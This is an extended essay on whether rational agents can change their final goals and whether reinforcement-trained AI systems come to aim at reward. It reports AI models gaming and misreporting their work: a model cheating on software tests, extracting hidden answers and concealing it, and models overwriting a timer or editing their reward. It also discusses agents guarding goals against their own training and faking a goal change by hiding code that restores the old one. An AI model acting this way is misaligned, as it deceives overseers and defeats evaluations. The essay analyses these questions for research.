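Steve Omohundro, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom make an argument of this kind in their work on advanced AI. They hold that, with some exceptions, a rational agent won't change its final goal, because doing so would make that goal less likely to be achieved. Yudkowsky's example is Gandhi, who doesn't want to kill anyone. He would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he can see that people would die if he took it.

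The standard example in AI is a machine whose only final goal is to produce as many paper clips as possible. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), something prompts the machine to consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. Since it hasn't switched yet, it judges each goal by how many paper clips pursuing it would produce.

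Let *U* be the agent's present utility function and *U*′ the one it might adopt. If it keeps *U*, it will follow the policy π that is best for *U*. If it switches, it will follow π′, which is best for *U*′. It judges both futures by *U*:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[U]$$

The inequality holds because π is by definition the policy with the highest expected *U*. If π would produce a million paper clips and π′ a hundred, the agent keeps its goal. This assumes that switching goals affects only what the agent does afterwards.

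The argument relies on only a modest idea of rationality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), a person is instrumentally rational insofar as she adopts suitable means to her ends, and some philosophers have argued that this is all there is to practical rationality. If they are right, a rational agent could have a reason to change its final goal only if the change served that goal.

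Together, the two arguments are a problem for the moderate reading. The regress argument shows that everyone who chooses goals for reasons starts with a criterion she didn't choose for a reason, and the finality argument suggests that a rational person would keep that criterion for life.

Bostrom does allow exceptions. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he lists four situations in which an agent might serve its final goals best by changing them:

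- Other agents can see its goals and will treat it better if it changes them, for instance because they can then trust its promises.
- Other agents care what its goals are, and it has a reason to please or frustrate them.
- It has a final goal about its own goals, such as wanting to be moved by compassion rather than comfort.
- Part of its goal takes a lot of memory or computing to maintain and is unlikely ever to affect what it does.

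In each of these cases, switching has some effect besides changing the agent's later choices, so the inequality alone no longer settles whether to switch. The third case may be common among people. If the cello player wished she cared more about music and less about her salary, something she already wanted gave her a reason to change.

One objection is that people do change their final goals, and not only in those four situations. The usual reply is that evolution and upbringing gave people a jumble of competing drives instead of one well-defined final goal, so they never had anything truly final to change. That may well be true, but then the finality argument doesn't apply to people and can't show that they have a fixed criterion. At most it could show that they would have one if they were more rational.

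### When learning changes what a goal means

Wolfhart Totschnig, the philosopher who named the finality argument, argues against it in *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020). He thinks the argument wrongly treats an agent's goals as entirely separate from its beliefs about the world. An agent understands its goal in terms of its beliefs, so when those beliefs change, the goal can change too.

Suppose the paper-clip machine has become powerful enough to turn everything into paper clips. Following the philosopher Steve Petersen, Totschnig asks whether an object still counts as a paper clip once all the paper, and everyone who might clip it, has been turned into such objects. If the machine decides that a paper clip must be able to clip paper, it will stop long before using up the universe. Its designers can't predict its answer, because that depends on how it comes to understand what a tool is.

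Petersen suggests that designers might avoid the problem by specifying the alloy, the shape and the range of sizes. Totschnig replies that technical terms also depend on theories. The definition of the metre, for example, refers to light, a vacuum and the second. If physicists turned out to be badly wrong about light, a machine would have to decide what to do about instructions given in metres.

People would face the same problem if they inherited a goal that referred to something that doesn't exist, such as phlogiston. Suppose a firm's founder had left instructions in 1750 to remove as much phlogiston as possible from the town's furnaces. The directors could take the instructions literally and conclude that nobody can carry them out. Or they could ask what the founder would have wanted if he had known about oxygen, and perhaps install better ventilation. Either way, the result would be quite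 different from what the founder had in mind. Lawyers have a similar dispute over how to read old constitutions.

Totschnig also argues that learning can affect whether an agent accepts its goal as valid. An agent with a general understanding of the world would know that people set goals to further some value, and that no one has a reason to pursue a goal that furthers none. So it would adopt only goals that it could justify by values it recognised. Philosophers haven't settled where values come from, but Totschnig thinks we should expect the agent to change its original goal whether they come from the objective world, reason, evolution or its own will.

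His examples are good evidence that an agent can come to understand its goal differently, but they don't show that it would reject the goal. A machine that stops making clips because it has worked out what a paper clip is still has the goal of making paper clips. It is like the philosopher who always wanted to do what is right and learned from ethics what that is. The phlogiston case is closer to rejection, since the directors might give up their goal, but they would do so because phlogiston doesn't exist, not because they judged the goal unworthy.

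Rejecting a goal as invalid requires more than understanding that it has no justification. A machine could learn everything about why people set goals, conclude that nothing justifies making paper clips, and keep making them, just as people can understand a value without adopting it. Totschnig's argument works if an agent stops caring about a goal when it judges the goal unjustified. That may be true of many people, but a designer could apparently build an agent without this tendency, and Totschnig doesn't show that general intelligence would produce it.

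Even if an agent had the tendency, a defender of the finality argument could say that its values were its final goals all along. The machine would have wanted to serve some value, tried paper clips, and found that they didn't serve it. If values come from the objective world or from reason itself, two of the possibilities Totschnig considers, the values an agent discovers might never change. The agent would then set its own goals in a fairly impressive sense, but by a fixed criterion. This would support the weak reading, that innate drives and the present situation don't dictate goals, but count against the moderate one.

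In a commentary on Totschnig's article, *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, the computer scientist Louise Dennis (2020) agrees that an AI system might change its utility function, but for more practical reasons. The finality argument assumes that the agent predicts the effects of its actions correctly. A perfect model of the world would have to be as complex as the world, so every real agent will sometimes be wrong. An agent might therefore alter its utility function by mistake, while doing something it expected to produce more paper clips.

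Real agents also don't always choose the action with the highest expected utility. If thinking takes time or memory, an agent may do better to accept the first option that is good enough. Suppose the paper-clip machine accepts the first plan it expects to yield at least 900 clips. Keeping its goal would yield 1,000, but it first finds a plan that yields 950 and happens to replace its goal. It adopts that plan deliberately, and its goal changes. Dennis points out that in some branches of AI, a goal is a state of affairs that the agent either achieves or doesn't, so the machine might aim for *enough* paper clips and then be free to do something else.

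These points persuasively explain how goals might change in practice, but they don't show that an agent could change its final goal for a reason. The machine with the 950-clip plan had a reason to accept the plan but no reason to want the new goal that came with it, whereas the cello player thought that music was *better*.

Dennis comes closer to this when she asks how a computer might represent values. One possibility is a hierarchy of utility functions. The machine makes paper clips until a higher function, such as serving humanity, indicates that there are enough, then makes something else. Dennis notes that Totschnig would probably object that whatever sits at the top of the hierarchy is the real final goal. Another possibility is to write the values as symbolic rules. Engineers have designed an "ethical governor" for weapons that can veto a target under the laws of war, and others have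 extended the idea so that the ethical part of a system can make the rest of it consider new options. One can easily imagine a similar mechanism requiring a system to choose a different utility function. But Dennis doesn't see why a system should count as more autonomous because someone wrote its values as rules instead of numbers.

She also questions whether autonomy requires changing one's final goal. An agent that serves humanity by taking up and dropping hundreds of projects would look autonomous to most people, even if its utility function never changed. If the cello player has always wanted an absorbing life and has worked out for herself what that involves, it would be odd to deny that she runs her own life. This suggests that defenders of human autonomy may not need the moderate reading.

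### Whether giving up a goal is irrational

Totschnig disputes what goals are, while Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler accept that a rational agent need only take suitable means to its goals. They argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) that this requirement doesn't forbid the agent to change its goals. An agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to take the means to a goal it has.

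Suppose that on Monday the cello player wants a promotion for its own sake. On Monday night she stops wanting it, and on Tuesday she misses the meeting at which she would have got it. She seems not to have been irrational at any time, because she did nothing to prevent the promotion until she had stopped wanting it.

Most people's first reaction to someone who knowingly lets herself lose a goal is that she went wrong when she decided to. A critic develops this objection in the online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, using an example from the article. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. If she doesn't press a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight and never finish. She knows this and doesn't press it. The critic argues that her decision is irrational because she still wants a blue wall when she makes it, and keeping her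 goal is a necessary means to getting one. On this view, it doesn't matter that she won't mind on the second day.

Southan, Ward and Semler anticipate the objection. They accept that it is normally irrational to ensure that you will later lack the means to your end, as Marian would if she threw away her brushes. But they make an exception when she will lack the goal itself, because then she never fails to achieve a goal she still has.

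The exception seems more plausible for the cello player than for Marian. Some philosophers think that instrumental rationality only rules out having an end while refusing the means you believe it requires. A person can avoid this by taking the means or by dropping the end. The cello player avoids it if she stops wanting the promotion at the moment she decides to give it up. Marian doesn't, because she still wants a blue wall throughout the first day while refusing to do something she knows it requires. Her case looks much more like throwing away the brushes. So the timing problem may show that a rational agent can drop a final goal outright, but not that it can let itself lose one it still has.

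Other critics say that the argument depends on a peculiar kind of agent. Write *V*<sub>*t*</sub> for the agent's values at time *t* and *s*<sub>*t*</sub> for the state of the world then. One commenter distinguishes an agent that judges the whole future by its present values from an agent that judges each moment by whatever values it will have at that moment:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t V_0(s_t)\right] \qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t V_t(s_t)\right]$$

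Suppose a blue wall is worth 10 to Marian, pressing the button costs her 1, and if she loses her goal she will be so easily pleased that a wall of any colour is worth 10. By her present values, pressing scores 9 and not pressing scores 0. By the values she will have at the time, not pressing scores 10, so she should not press. But an agent that judged outcomes by its future values would want to swap all its goals for easier ones straight away. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Tom Everitt and colleagues proved, roughly, that agents will change their utility functions if they judge the future by the functions they will have then, and will resist a change if they anticipate its effects and judge them by their present functions.

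Southan replies that the argument doesn't assume either formula. He says that giving up a goal neither satisfies nor dissatisfies the agent. He claims only that AI systems wouldn't be instrumentally irrational if they abandoned their goals, not that they will abandon them. He also accepts that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it. Another commenter thinks the argument succeeds only by separating goals from desires. Someone who tells her boss that finishing a report is her goal, but has no desire to finish it, doesn't really have that goal. If having a goal includes being disposed to prevent its failure, an agent will resist losing the goal whether or not rationality requires it to.

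The timing problem affects the finality argument only as a claim about what a rational agent ought to do, not as a claim about what an optimising mechanism will do. A machine that always takes the action with the highest score on its present objective won't take one that ruins its score, whether or not it believes that doing so would be irrational. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, uses decision theory to examine what agents would choose if their basic desires were selected at random, and finds that instrumental rationality does bias them towards preserving their desires. A bias isn't a requirement, but it is most of what people worried about AI need for their argument. However, the claim that keeping a goal promotes it requires an account of what promoting a goal is, and Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that the existing accounts undermine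 the alarming conclusions people draw from such arguments.

The timing problem also doesn't give an agent a *reason* to change a final goal. Southan, Ward and Semler distinguish means-rationality (adopting suitable means to an end) from ends-rationality (choosing ends on the basis of reasons). They rely only on means-rationality because Bostrom's argument does, and they take it as obvious that an agent with ends-rationality might change its goals. An agent with only means-rationality could permissibly give up music for stamp-collecting, but it could also permissibly give up music without adopting another goal.

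For people, well-being may also be at stake. Southan points out that if a person is better off with a goal, abandoning it is a mistake by her own interests, even if she is not instrumentally irrational. If the cello player would have been happier as a manager, she has a reason to regret giving up her ambitions even if she no longer has them. An AI system without well-being could not make this kind of mistake.

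### Agents with a reason to rewrite their own goals

Bostrom's first two exceptions, about how other agents will respond, turn out to be larger than they look. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, describe many situations in which an artificial general intelligence (an AI system with abilities as broad as a person's) would have a reason to alter its own utility function. They list three conditions that usually have to hold:

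1. The agent expects to do better by its old utility function if it changes to a new one.
2. It cares how other agents will treat it.
3. Other agents can at least partly observe what its utility function is.

The first condition can be met because sometimes changing the utility function itself brings the benefit. The condition can seem contradictory because an agent that would do better by acting as the new function recommends could apparently just act that way and keep the old one. But Miller and colleagues imagine a villain with a scanner that reads utility functions, who will destroy everything the agent values unless it adopts a different one, so only changing its behaviour wouldn't satisfy him.

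Promises are a less violent example. Suppose the agent will gain 10 units of utility if Alice cooperates, and promises her a reward that will reduce its utility by 3. Once she has cooperated, it will end up with 7 if it keeps the promise and 10 if it breaks it, so it will break it. Alice foresees this and doesn't cooperate, so the agent gets nothing. Now suppose the agent first changes its utility function to include a penalty of 5 for breaking its word, and lets Alice see the change. Breaking the promise would now leave it with only 5, so it will keep the promise. Alice cooperates, and the agent ends up with 7 instead of 0 by its *old* utility function.

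Philosophers have discussed similar cases about people. Two prisoners who each want only to minimise their own time in jail would both serve less time if they cared more about keeping promises to each other than about jail. Similarly, suppose the cello player takes up the cello for fame, and the best teacher in town accepts only pupils who love music for its own sake and is good at spotting those who don't. All three conditions hold, so her wish for fame gives her a reason to come to love music for its own sake. She probably can't make herself do it overnight, but she could go to concerts, spend time with musicians and hope that it happens.

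A chain of such changes can end very badly by the standards of the agent that began it. Miller and colleagues describe a machine that wants only paper clips and forms an alliance with another that wants only thumbtacks. To trust each other, both switch to valuing the two equally. They then meet a third machine, which loves thumbtacks, hates paper clips and threatens war unless they come to feel the same. With invented numbers, the paper-clip machine's position is:

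| Situation | Paper clips | Thumbtacks | By its first function | By its second function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alliance | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Alliance | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| War with the third machine | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Giving in to the third machine | 0 | 20 | 0 | 10 |

The machine joins the alliance because 12 is better than 10 by its first function. When the threat comes, it gives in because 10 is better than 4 by its second function. Each change was rational at the time, but the machine, which once wanted only paper clips, now wants to get rid of them. The careerist who became an artist in stages changed in a similar way.

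The example matters for the moderate reading because no single criterion guided both changes. The machine always had a criterion, as the regress requires, and always followed the logic of the finality argument, but it ended with a different criterion from the one it started with. The finality argument therefore doesn't show that a machine's criterion will stay fixed in a world with other agents, even if the machine is perfectly rational.

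A careful machine could prevent this by also making itself unwilling, when it joins the alliance, ever to accept a change that is bad by its *first* function. That clause would be a fixed criterion and would keep the machine from giving in. But Miller and colleagues point out that allies will trust a machine less if it is still governed by its old goals, so the clause would reduce the benefit of changing. The machine would also have a reason to fake the change, perhaps by hiding a program that later restores the old function, and its allies would look for such a program.

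How much of this applies depends on the agent's surroundings. Miller and colleagues think an agent far more powerful than everything around it would probably keep its utility function, since it needn't care how others treat it. An agent among fierce competitors of similar power might give up almost all of its original function. People are much closer to the second situation, since most depend on others throughout their lives. But they can't rewrite their goals at will, and others can only guess at them.

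In all these cases, the agent adopts a new goal because having it will be useful. The cello player can love music because a teacher required it, but people don't usually give that kind of reason for loving music. Several philosophers have tried to explain how a person could adopt a final end because it is worth having, without measuring it against a fixed standard.

### Ends that adjust to one another

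In Richardson's method, a person makes a vague end more specific by adding details about what, where, when, how or with whom, so that achieving the specific end would also count as achieving the vague one. For example, someone who wants an absorbing life might specify that end as spending their days playing string quartets, which is one version of an absorbing life. Buying a cello would only be a means to it.

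The cello player could have specified "an absorbing life" in many ways, and she can't pick one by calculation. She checks how each fits with her other ends. Solo practice would fit badly with her friendships, so she decides on quartets. Quartets don't pay, so she looks again at what she meant by security, and finds that she cares about not being in debt and hardly at all about owning a house. Later she may revise the end she started with. After a few years in a quartet, she might think that being absorbed was never quite what mattered to her, and that she values making something with other people.

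This gives her a way to get from reinterpreting an end to rejecting it, which Totschnig's machine lacked. If status, however she specifies it, keeps conflicting with friendship, honesty and music, she has a reason to drop it. The reason comes from her other ends, so she doesn't need an end that ranks above them all. This possibility is missing from the finality argument because that argument begins with a single final goal, which leaves nothing else to judge the goal by.

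A defender of fixed objectives can reply that several ends are equivalent to one utility function that weighs them all, which would be true if the person deliberating had a complete and stable ranking of every combination of status, friendship and music. On Richardson's account she doesn't begin with one, because she is still deliberating about what each end amounts to and how much it matters. The more serious worry is that coherence is too easy to achieve. She could have made her ends fit together by dropping friendship and honesty and keeping status. Richardson would say that she should give up whatever she is less firmly attached to on reflection, but how firmly she is attached to honesty may depend on how her parents raised her.

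Richardson's account supports the moderate reading, although the requirement that a person's goals fit together stays fixed. It does not support the strong reading, that people choose some goals without any prior criterion, because every revision depends on goals the person already has.

### An end that asks for other ends

By contrast, a person achieves what Schmidtz calls a maieutic end by acquiring other ends. Suppose the cello player had not yet thought of the cello when she resigned and wanted only to find something to devote herself to. After trying pottery and local politics, she heard a cello and knew she had found it, and she now plays for the sake of playing.

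Her wish to find something is an unusual final goal, because she can achieve it only by acquiring another. The finality argument assumes that adopting a new final goal serves the old one badly, which is true of a goal like making paper clips but false of a maieutic end. If she had protected her goal by refusing to care about anything new, she would have failed to achieve it. A perfectly rational agent that began with a maieutic end would therefore adopt a new final goal for a reason. This is close to Bostrom's third exception, about agents with preferences concerning their own goals. It also answers the regress about as well as anything could, because her first criterion, which she didn't choose for a reason, was satisfied once she found the cello.

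As with Kate, the maieutic end may only have become inactive. If the cello player breaks her wrist at 60 and looks for a new pursuit by her old standard, she probably had that standard throughout. But music may have changed what she looks for. She might now want something that takes decades to learn, or something she can do in a group, and might never have cared about either if she had become a potter. Schmidtz's account defends the moderate reading, and cases where a pursuit changes what someone looks for would be evidence for it. The account doesn't support the strong reading, since she was already looking for something to devote herself to and rejected pottery because it didn't offer that.

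### Commitment where reasons run out

Ruth Chang starts from choices that a person's existing reasons don't settle. Suppose the cello player has thought as hard as she can about the job and the cello, and neither seems better. They don't seem equally good either, because then a small rise in salary would make the job better than the cello, and it doesn't. Chang says that such options are "on a par", meaning that they can be compared, unlike things that share no common measure, but neither is better and they aren't equal.

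In *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will* (2013), Chang argues that a person can then do more than pick one at random. She can commit herself, putting her will behind some feature of an option and so making it a reason *for her*. The beauty of the music was already a reason for the cello player to play, but not a decisive one. By committing to it, she gains an additional reason, which her colleague in the same position doesn't have, and the cello becomes the better choice for her.

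Many philosophers doubt that anyone can create reasons in this way. Raz, in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, observes that a murderer can't give himself a reason to poison someone just by making it his goal to kill that person. If he could, adopting any goal would be enough to justify it. Chang can answer this example, because on her account a commitment creates reasons only when a person's existing reasons don't settle the matter, and the reasons against poisoning people do settle it. But this restriction doesn't explain how a commitment can create reasons at all. If wanting something doesn't create a reason when existing reasons settle the matter, her account still needs an argument that committing to it does so when they don't.

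There is some evidence that deciding makes a difference in just these cases. When a person could permissibly pursue any of several incompatible ends, the means she has reason to take seem to depend on which end she has chosen. The lives of a cellist and an architect may both be worth having, but buying a drawing board is pointless for a cellist who doesn't intend to be an architect. This is a problem for the view, considered in *Intention and Prediction in Means End Reasoning* (2020), that the reasons for an end carry over to the means whether or not anyone has decided to pursue that end.

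This supports Chang only in part. Lessons make sense for someone who has chosen the cello because she will use what she learns, whereas she would not use a drawing board. Her decision may give her reason to book lessons just by changing what will happen, without making the music matter more than it did before. We could perhaps tell the difference if an equally good chance to become an architect came up a year later and she would lose nothing by switching. She would have a reason to turn it down if commitment creates reasons, but if commitment only affects what will happen, she would be as free to choose either life as she was at the beginning.

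Chang comes nearest to defending the strong reading. Nothing the cello player cared about settled her choice between the cello and the job, so she made the final step without a criterion. But her values had already ruled out burglary and thousands of other lives, leaving only the cello and the job. The strong reading requires a goal that nothing she already cared about guided her towards, and Chang's account doesn't provide one. It supports the more limited claim that existing values sometimes leave several final goals open, and a person can settle on one without a further criterion.

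Within those limits, the cello player does choose her goal, but not quite *for* a reason, because on Chang's account she has the decisive reason only after she has committed herself. Strawson would add that if she committed herself to the cello and not the job because of how she is, she didn't choose to be that way, and if nothing about her explains the commitment, it looks like luck. Chang could reply that what matters is whether the commitment is hers, not whether she chose everything that led to it. This is a fair answer if we want to know whether people can settle their own ends. Like the other accounts, though, it doesn't give them the ultimate responsibility that Strawson thinks is impossible.

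## Whether agents trained by reward are reward maximisers

Strawson's regress leads back to a criterion that a person never chose. An AI system trained by reinforcement learning seems to have its first criterion written down, in the reward function its designers gave it, and it is natural to conclude that the system wants reward. It would then be a reward maximiser, an agent that aims at reward itself and would rather get reward without doing the task than do the task without getting reward. If training reliably produces such agents, they will have the kind of fixed final goal that people may lack.

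### How a reward changes a policy

Reinforcement learning often uses a policy-gradient method. Write θ for the agent's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and π<sub>θ</sub>(*a* | *s*) for the probability that it takes action *a* in state *s*. After each attempt at a task, the training program does three things:

1. It records the agent's actions and the total reward *R*(τ) for the attempt τ.
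2. It works out which small change to θ would have made each of those actions more probable.
3. It changes θ in that direction, by an amount proportional to the reward.

On average, this moves θ in the direction that raises the expected reward *J* fastest:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, R(\tau)\right]$$

A hypothetical robot either grabs at the floor or doesn't. It grabs with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>), where *z* is the sum of a weight for litter, if there is any, and a weight for blue walls, if the room has them. Both weights start at 0. In a blue room with litter, the robot happens to grab and earns a reward of 1. With a step size of 1, both weights rise to 0.5.

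| Situation | Chance of grabbing before | Chance of grabbing after |
|---|---|---|
| Litter, blue room | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Litter, green room | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| No litter, blue room | 0.50 | 0.62 |

The reward only set the size of the change. The robot never receives it as an input and has no parameter that represents it. The robot has also become more likely to grab at nothing in blue rooms, a habit it should unlearn if later training penalises useless grabs.

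The common summary that reward strengthens whatever computation came before it isn't true in general. For example, the robot's weight for blue walls was 0, so the walls had no influence on its decision, yet the update strengthened that weight. Alex Turner originally used this summary in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), but corrected himself that November. It is safer to say that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain kinds of situation.

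### Turner's pizza

Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argues that agents trained by reward won't primarily aim at reward. Suppose you go out for pizza with friends. The taste releases reward in your brain, which makes the thoughts and decisions that led to the bite more likely next time. Perhaps you were thinking that seeing your friends would be fun and that the pizza shop was nearby. Neither thought is about reward, so you become someone who likes going out for pizza. If you had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, you would have moved a little towards being a reward maximiser. Turner accepts that this happens to some people.

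Turner argues that selecting agents that get a lot of reward need not produce reward maximisers, since evolution selected for genetic fitness and people don't aim at that. Selecting for reward selects equally strongly for whatever always accompanies it. We can give the robot a third weight, for expecting a reward. As long as it expects a reward exactly when there is litter, the weights for litter and for expected reward rise together, and training can't favour one over the other.

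Suppose the robot has come to care about litter and discovers a button that delivers reward. It can predict that pressing the button would train it to keep pressing and leave the litter on the floor, so it has a reason not to press. This is the finality argument again, because the robot is protecting its goal from its own training. Turner thinks people usually avoid stimulating their own reward systems for a similar reason.

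One of Turner's footnotes seems to weaken his case. He thinks most people who weren't really hungry would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over pizza without the pleasure. That is close to the choice that defines a reward maximiser, though he doubts that pleasure is the same as the brain's learning signal. In September 2023 he also added a note that the essay concerns model-free policy-gradient methods, which learn what to do without learning to predict what will happen next.

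His view of these methods has some experimental support. Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a video game in which a coin, the only source of reward, was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still ran to the end and often ignored the coin, because they had learned to pursue something that had accompanied reward during training.

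### Campolo's disagreement

Campolo agrees with Turner that people aren't simple reward maximisers. But while Turner treats people as reinforcement learners and revises the usual account of what reward does, Campolo accepts the usual account and denies that reinforcement learning is a good model of people. He thinks people don't spend their lives stimulating their reward systems because what they judge worth doing competes with their other drives when they act.

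These explanations are hard to test against each other. In the experiments where a label turned an abstract picture into a reward, people's goals affected what counted as rewarding, which wouldn't happen in a simple reinforcement learner with a fixed reward function. But the participants still learned by trial and error once they had the goal. So reinforcement learning may describe part of what people do without explaining where their goals come from.

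Campolo also thinks "reward maximisation" is a fair description of the algorithms. He considers AIXI a good abstraction of many of them. This theoretical agent takes every computable world into account and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Turner agrees that AIXI maximises reward, but he knows of no real training method that produces anything close to it.

They also disagree about convergence theorems, which show that under certain conditions a learning algorithm ends up with an optimal policy. Value iteration, for example, repeatedly sets the value of each state to its own reward plus the discounted value of the best state the agent can reach from it. With each repetition, a large reward can raise the values of states further away. Suppose a drug with a one-off reward of 200 is three steps from the cello player's life as a musician. With γ at 0.9, it is worth 0.9³ × 200,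 or about 146, which is more than the 80 she gets from playing for ever. The optimal policy is therefore to take the drug, even if she has never wanted it. Turner concludes that if learning were guaranteed to make reward your aim, your own learning algorithm could force you to become an addict.

Real agents avoid this because they don't meet the theorems' conditions. For learning by trial and error, these typically require the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, and the step sizes α<sub>*n*</sub> to shrink at a suitable rate:

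$$\sum_n \alpha_n = \infty, \qquad \sum_n \alpha_n^2 < \infty$$

Step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on would work. But a robot that tried everything would soon destroy itself. A language model that writes 20 tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10<sup>94</sup> possible replies and won't try them all even once. An agent that could edit its own code might also set its step size to zero, which would end learning. Even without these problems, the usual guarantees can fail when a neural network only approximates the values or the policy.

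Turner asked Campolo for an interesting task on which such a theorem applies to PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method. Campolo said he wasn't familiar with PPO, but that if he puts reward in place A and the agent learns to go to A, the method has worked well enough, whether or not the theorem strictly applies. He added that nobody would use reinforcement learning if this rarely happened.

This is a good defence of using optimisation as a description. Turner accepts that the agent reliably reaches A, but he thinks that calling it a reward maximiser encourages people to expect it to follow the reward elsewhere. That expectation was wrong for the agents that ran past the coin, whose behaviour fitted reward maximisation throughout training but stopped fitting it when the coin moved.

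### When an agent could come to aim at reward

An agent that plans could aim at reward directly. If it predicts the reward each possible plan would bring and picks the plan with the highest predicted reward, it represents reward and searches for it, which is optimisation as mechanism. *When is reward ever the optimization target* discusses how common such algorithms are, and reports that the writer gwern argued against Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of them.

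Even a planner needn't want the reward signal, though. Suppose the robot can collect litter or hack the computer that records its rewards:

| Plan | Reward the computer will record | Score by the robot's present model of reward |
|---|---|---|
| Collect litter | 1 | 1 |
| Hack the computer | 100 | 0 |

If a robot plans by predicting the reward that a computer will record, it will hack the computer. A robot that has instead learned "litter in the bin is worth 1", and scores predicted states by that rule, will collect the litter. Both plan with an explicit reward model, but only the first is a reward maximiser in the relevant sense.

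Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, describes an agent whose desires could drift from the second kind towards the first. It has a model of the world, a fixed reward function, and learned desires that it uses to judge plans. After each experience, a learning algorithm adjusts the desires so that they predict reward better. The longer this continues, the better the desires fit the reward function, including its mistakes. If the reward function rewards human approval, the agent may eventually want to force people to approve. But it might foresee the change and avoid the experiences that would cause it, as Byrnes avoids cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted. So its final desires may depend on whether it understands its own training before those desires have changed much.

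An agent could also learn to choose whatever it expects the grader to reward. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected in the comments on Turner's essay that an agent that understands its situation will tend to do better in training this way than by trying to complete the task. If a camera grades the robot, it might misjudge 5 pieces of litter in 100, rewarding the robot for pushing them under the rug but not for binning them. A robot that always uses the bin would then earn 95 points, while one that predicts the camera's grading would earn 100. The weights for litter and for expected reward would no longer rise together, and the weight for expected reward would have an advantage.

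Byrnes replied that after its first few rewards an agent might want to complete the task, to get reward, or both. If it mostly wants to complete the task and is clever enough, it can avoid situations that would change what it wants. He would therefore weaken Turner's claim from "won't" to "won't necessarily". Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, pointed out that an agent can avoid some errors in the reward more easily than others. If the only way to get reward without completing the task is to seize control of the reward system, the agent can avoid ever trying it, but it can't avoid small errors that turn up in every batch of training. This seems a serious problem for Turner's view, since people who grade an AI system's work probably make small errors all the time.

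Turner has since become less confident about language models. He used to argue that an agent would have to start seeking reward early in training, before it knew what reward was. That may be true of children, who love their friends long before they hear about the brain's reward system. But a language model has read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so it can already have thoughts about reward that training could strengthen. It may also have read that clever AI systems always seek reward, and start to behave that way. Turner still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a reward maximiser unless someone tries to create one.

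### What cheating shows about a model's aims

Language models often cheat on programming tests, for example by writing the expected answers into the program instead of solving the problem. People call this "reward hacking", but it could come from several aims:

| What the model wants | If a test has a loophole | If it can raise its recorded reward while failing the test |
|---|---|---|
| To do what the user intended | Solves the problem | Leaves the record alone |
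| To pass the test | Uses the loophole | Leaves the record alone |
| To get reward | Uses the loophole | Changes the record |

Cheating on a test is evidence against the first aim, but it doesn't distinguish between the other two. Turner similarly separates using loopholes, which he calls "specification gaming", from seeking the reward signal for its own sake, and says that nearly all the known cases are specification gaming.

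GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, is a striking recent case. METR (2026), which tests the abilities of AI systems, tried to measure the length of software tasks that the model can complete half the time, based on how long a person would need. It detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard set-up. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model exploited faults in the testing software, extracted answers it was not supposed to see, and tried to conceal what it had done. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave an estimate of about 11.3 hours. Counting cheating as success raises the estimate to over 270 hours. METR didn't regard either figure as reliable. OpenAI's communications and legal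 team had to approve METR's post before publication, so it isn't a fully independent account, although it reflects poorly on OpenAI.

These results are strong evidence that the model often did something other than what the testers wanted, but much weaker evidence that it wanted reward. METR was testing the model, not training it, so passing a test earned no reward. A reward maximiser that understood this would have had no motive to cheat. Perhaps the model mistook the test for training, or perhaps it had learned to get tests to pass by any means and kept doing so. Hiding what it had done suggests that it could predict disapproval, but it could do that without caring about reward.

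We also can't infer from the cheating alone that training rewarded it. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* points out that "reward hacking", in one common sense, is a relation between a model, the reward function used to train it and what the developers wanted. Someone who sees only the model's behaviour can't tell whether it is repeating a trick that earned reward or has picked up a bad habit some other way.

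The model's written reasoning is limited evidence of whether it values reward for its own sake. Turner notes that if a model writes that it should do something "to get higher reward", it may value reward in this way, but it may also be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, imitating what it has read about AI, or treating reward as a means to something else.

The best test is to give a model access to its own reward. In a study published in 2024, Anthropic trained versions of its model Claude on a series of tasks with loopholes, progressing from easy ones, such as flattering the user, to ones that were harder to find. It then tested whether the models would edit their own reward function, which they had not been trained to do. By Turner's count, they did so in only 8 of about 33,000 trials. This fits his prediction, but the models were much less capable than today's. Some cases are also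 hard to classify. One model, asked to make a function run faster, overwrote the timer so that it showed zero. Byrnes would call this specification gaming, because he would count the timer as an input to the reward function, like a camera, but it is not very far from changing the reward itself.

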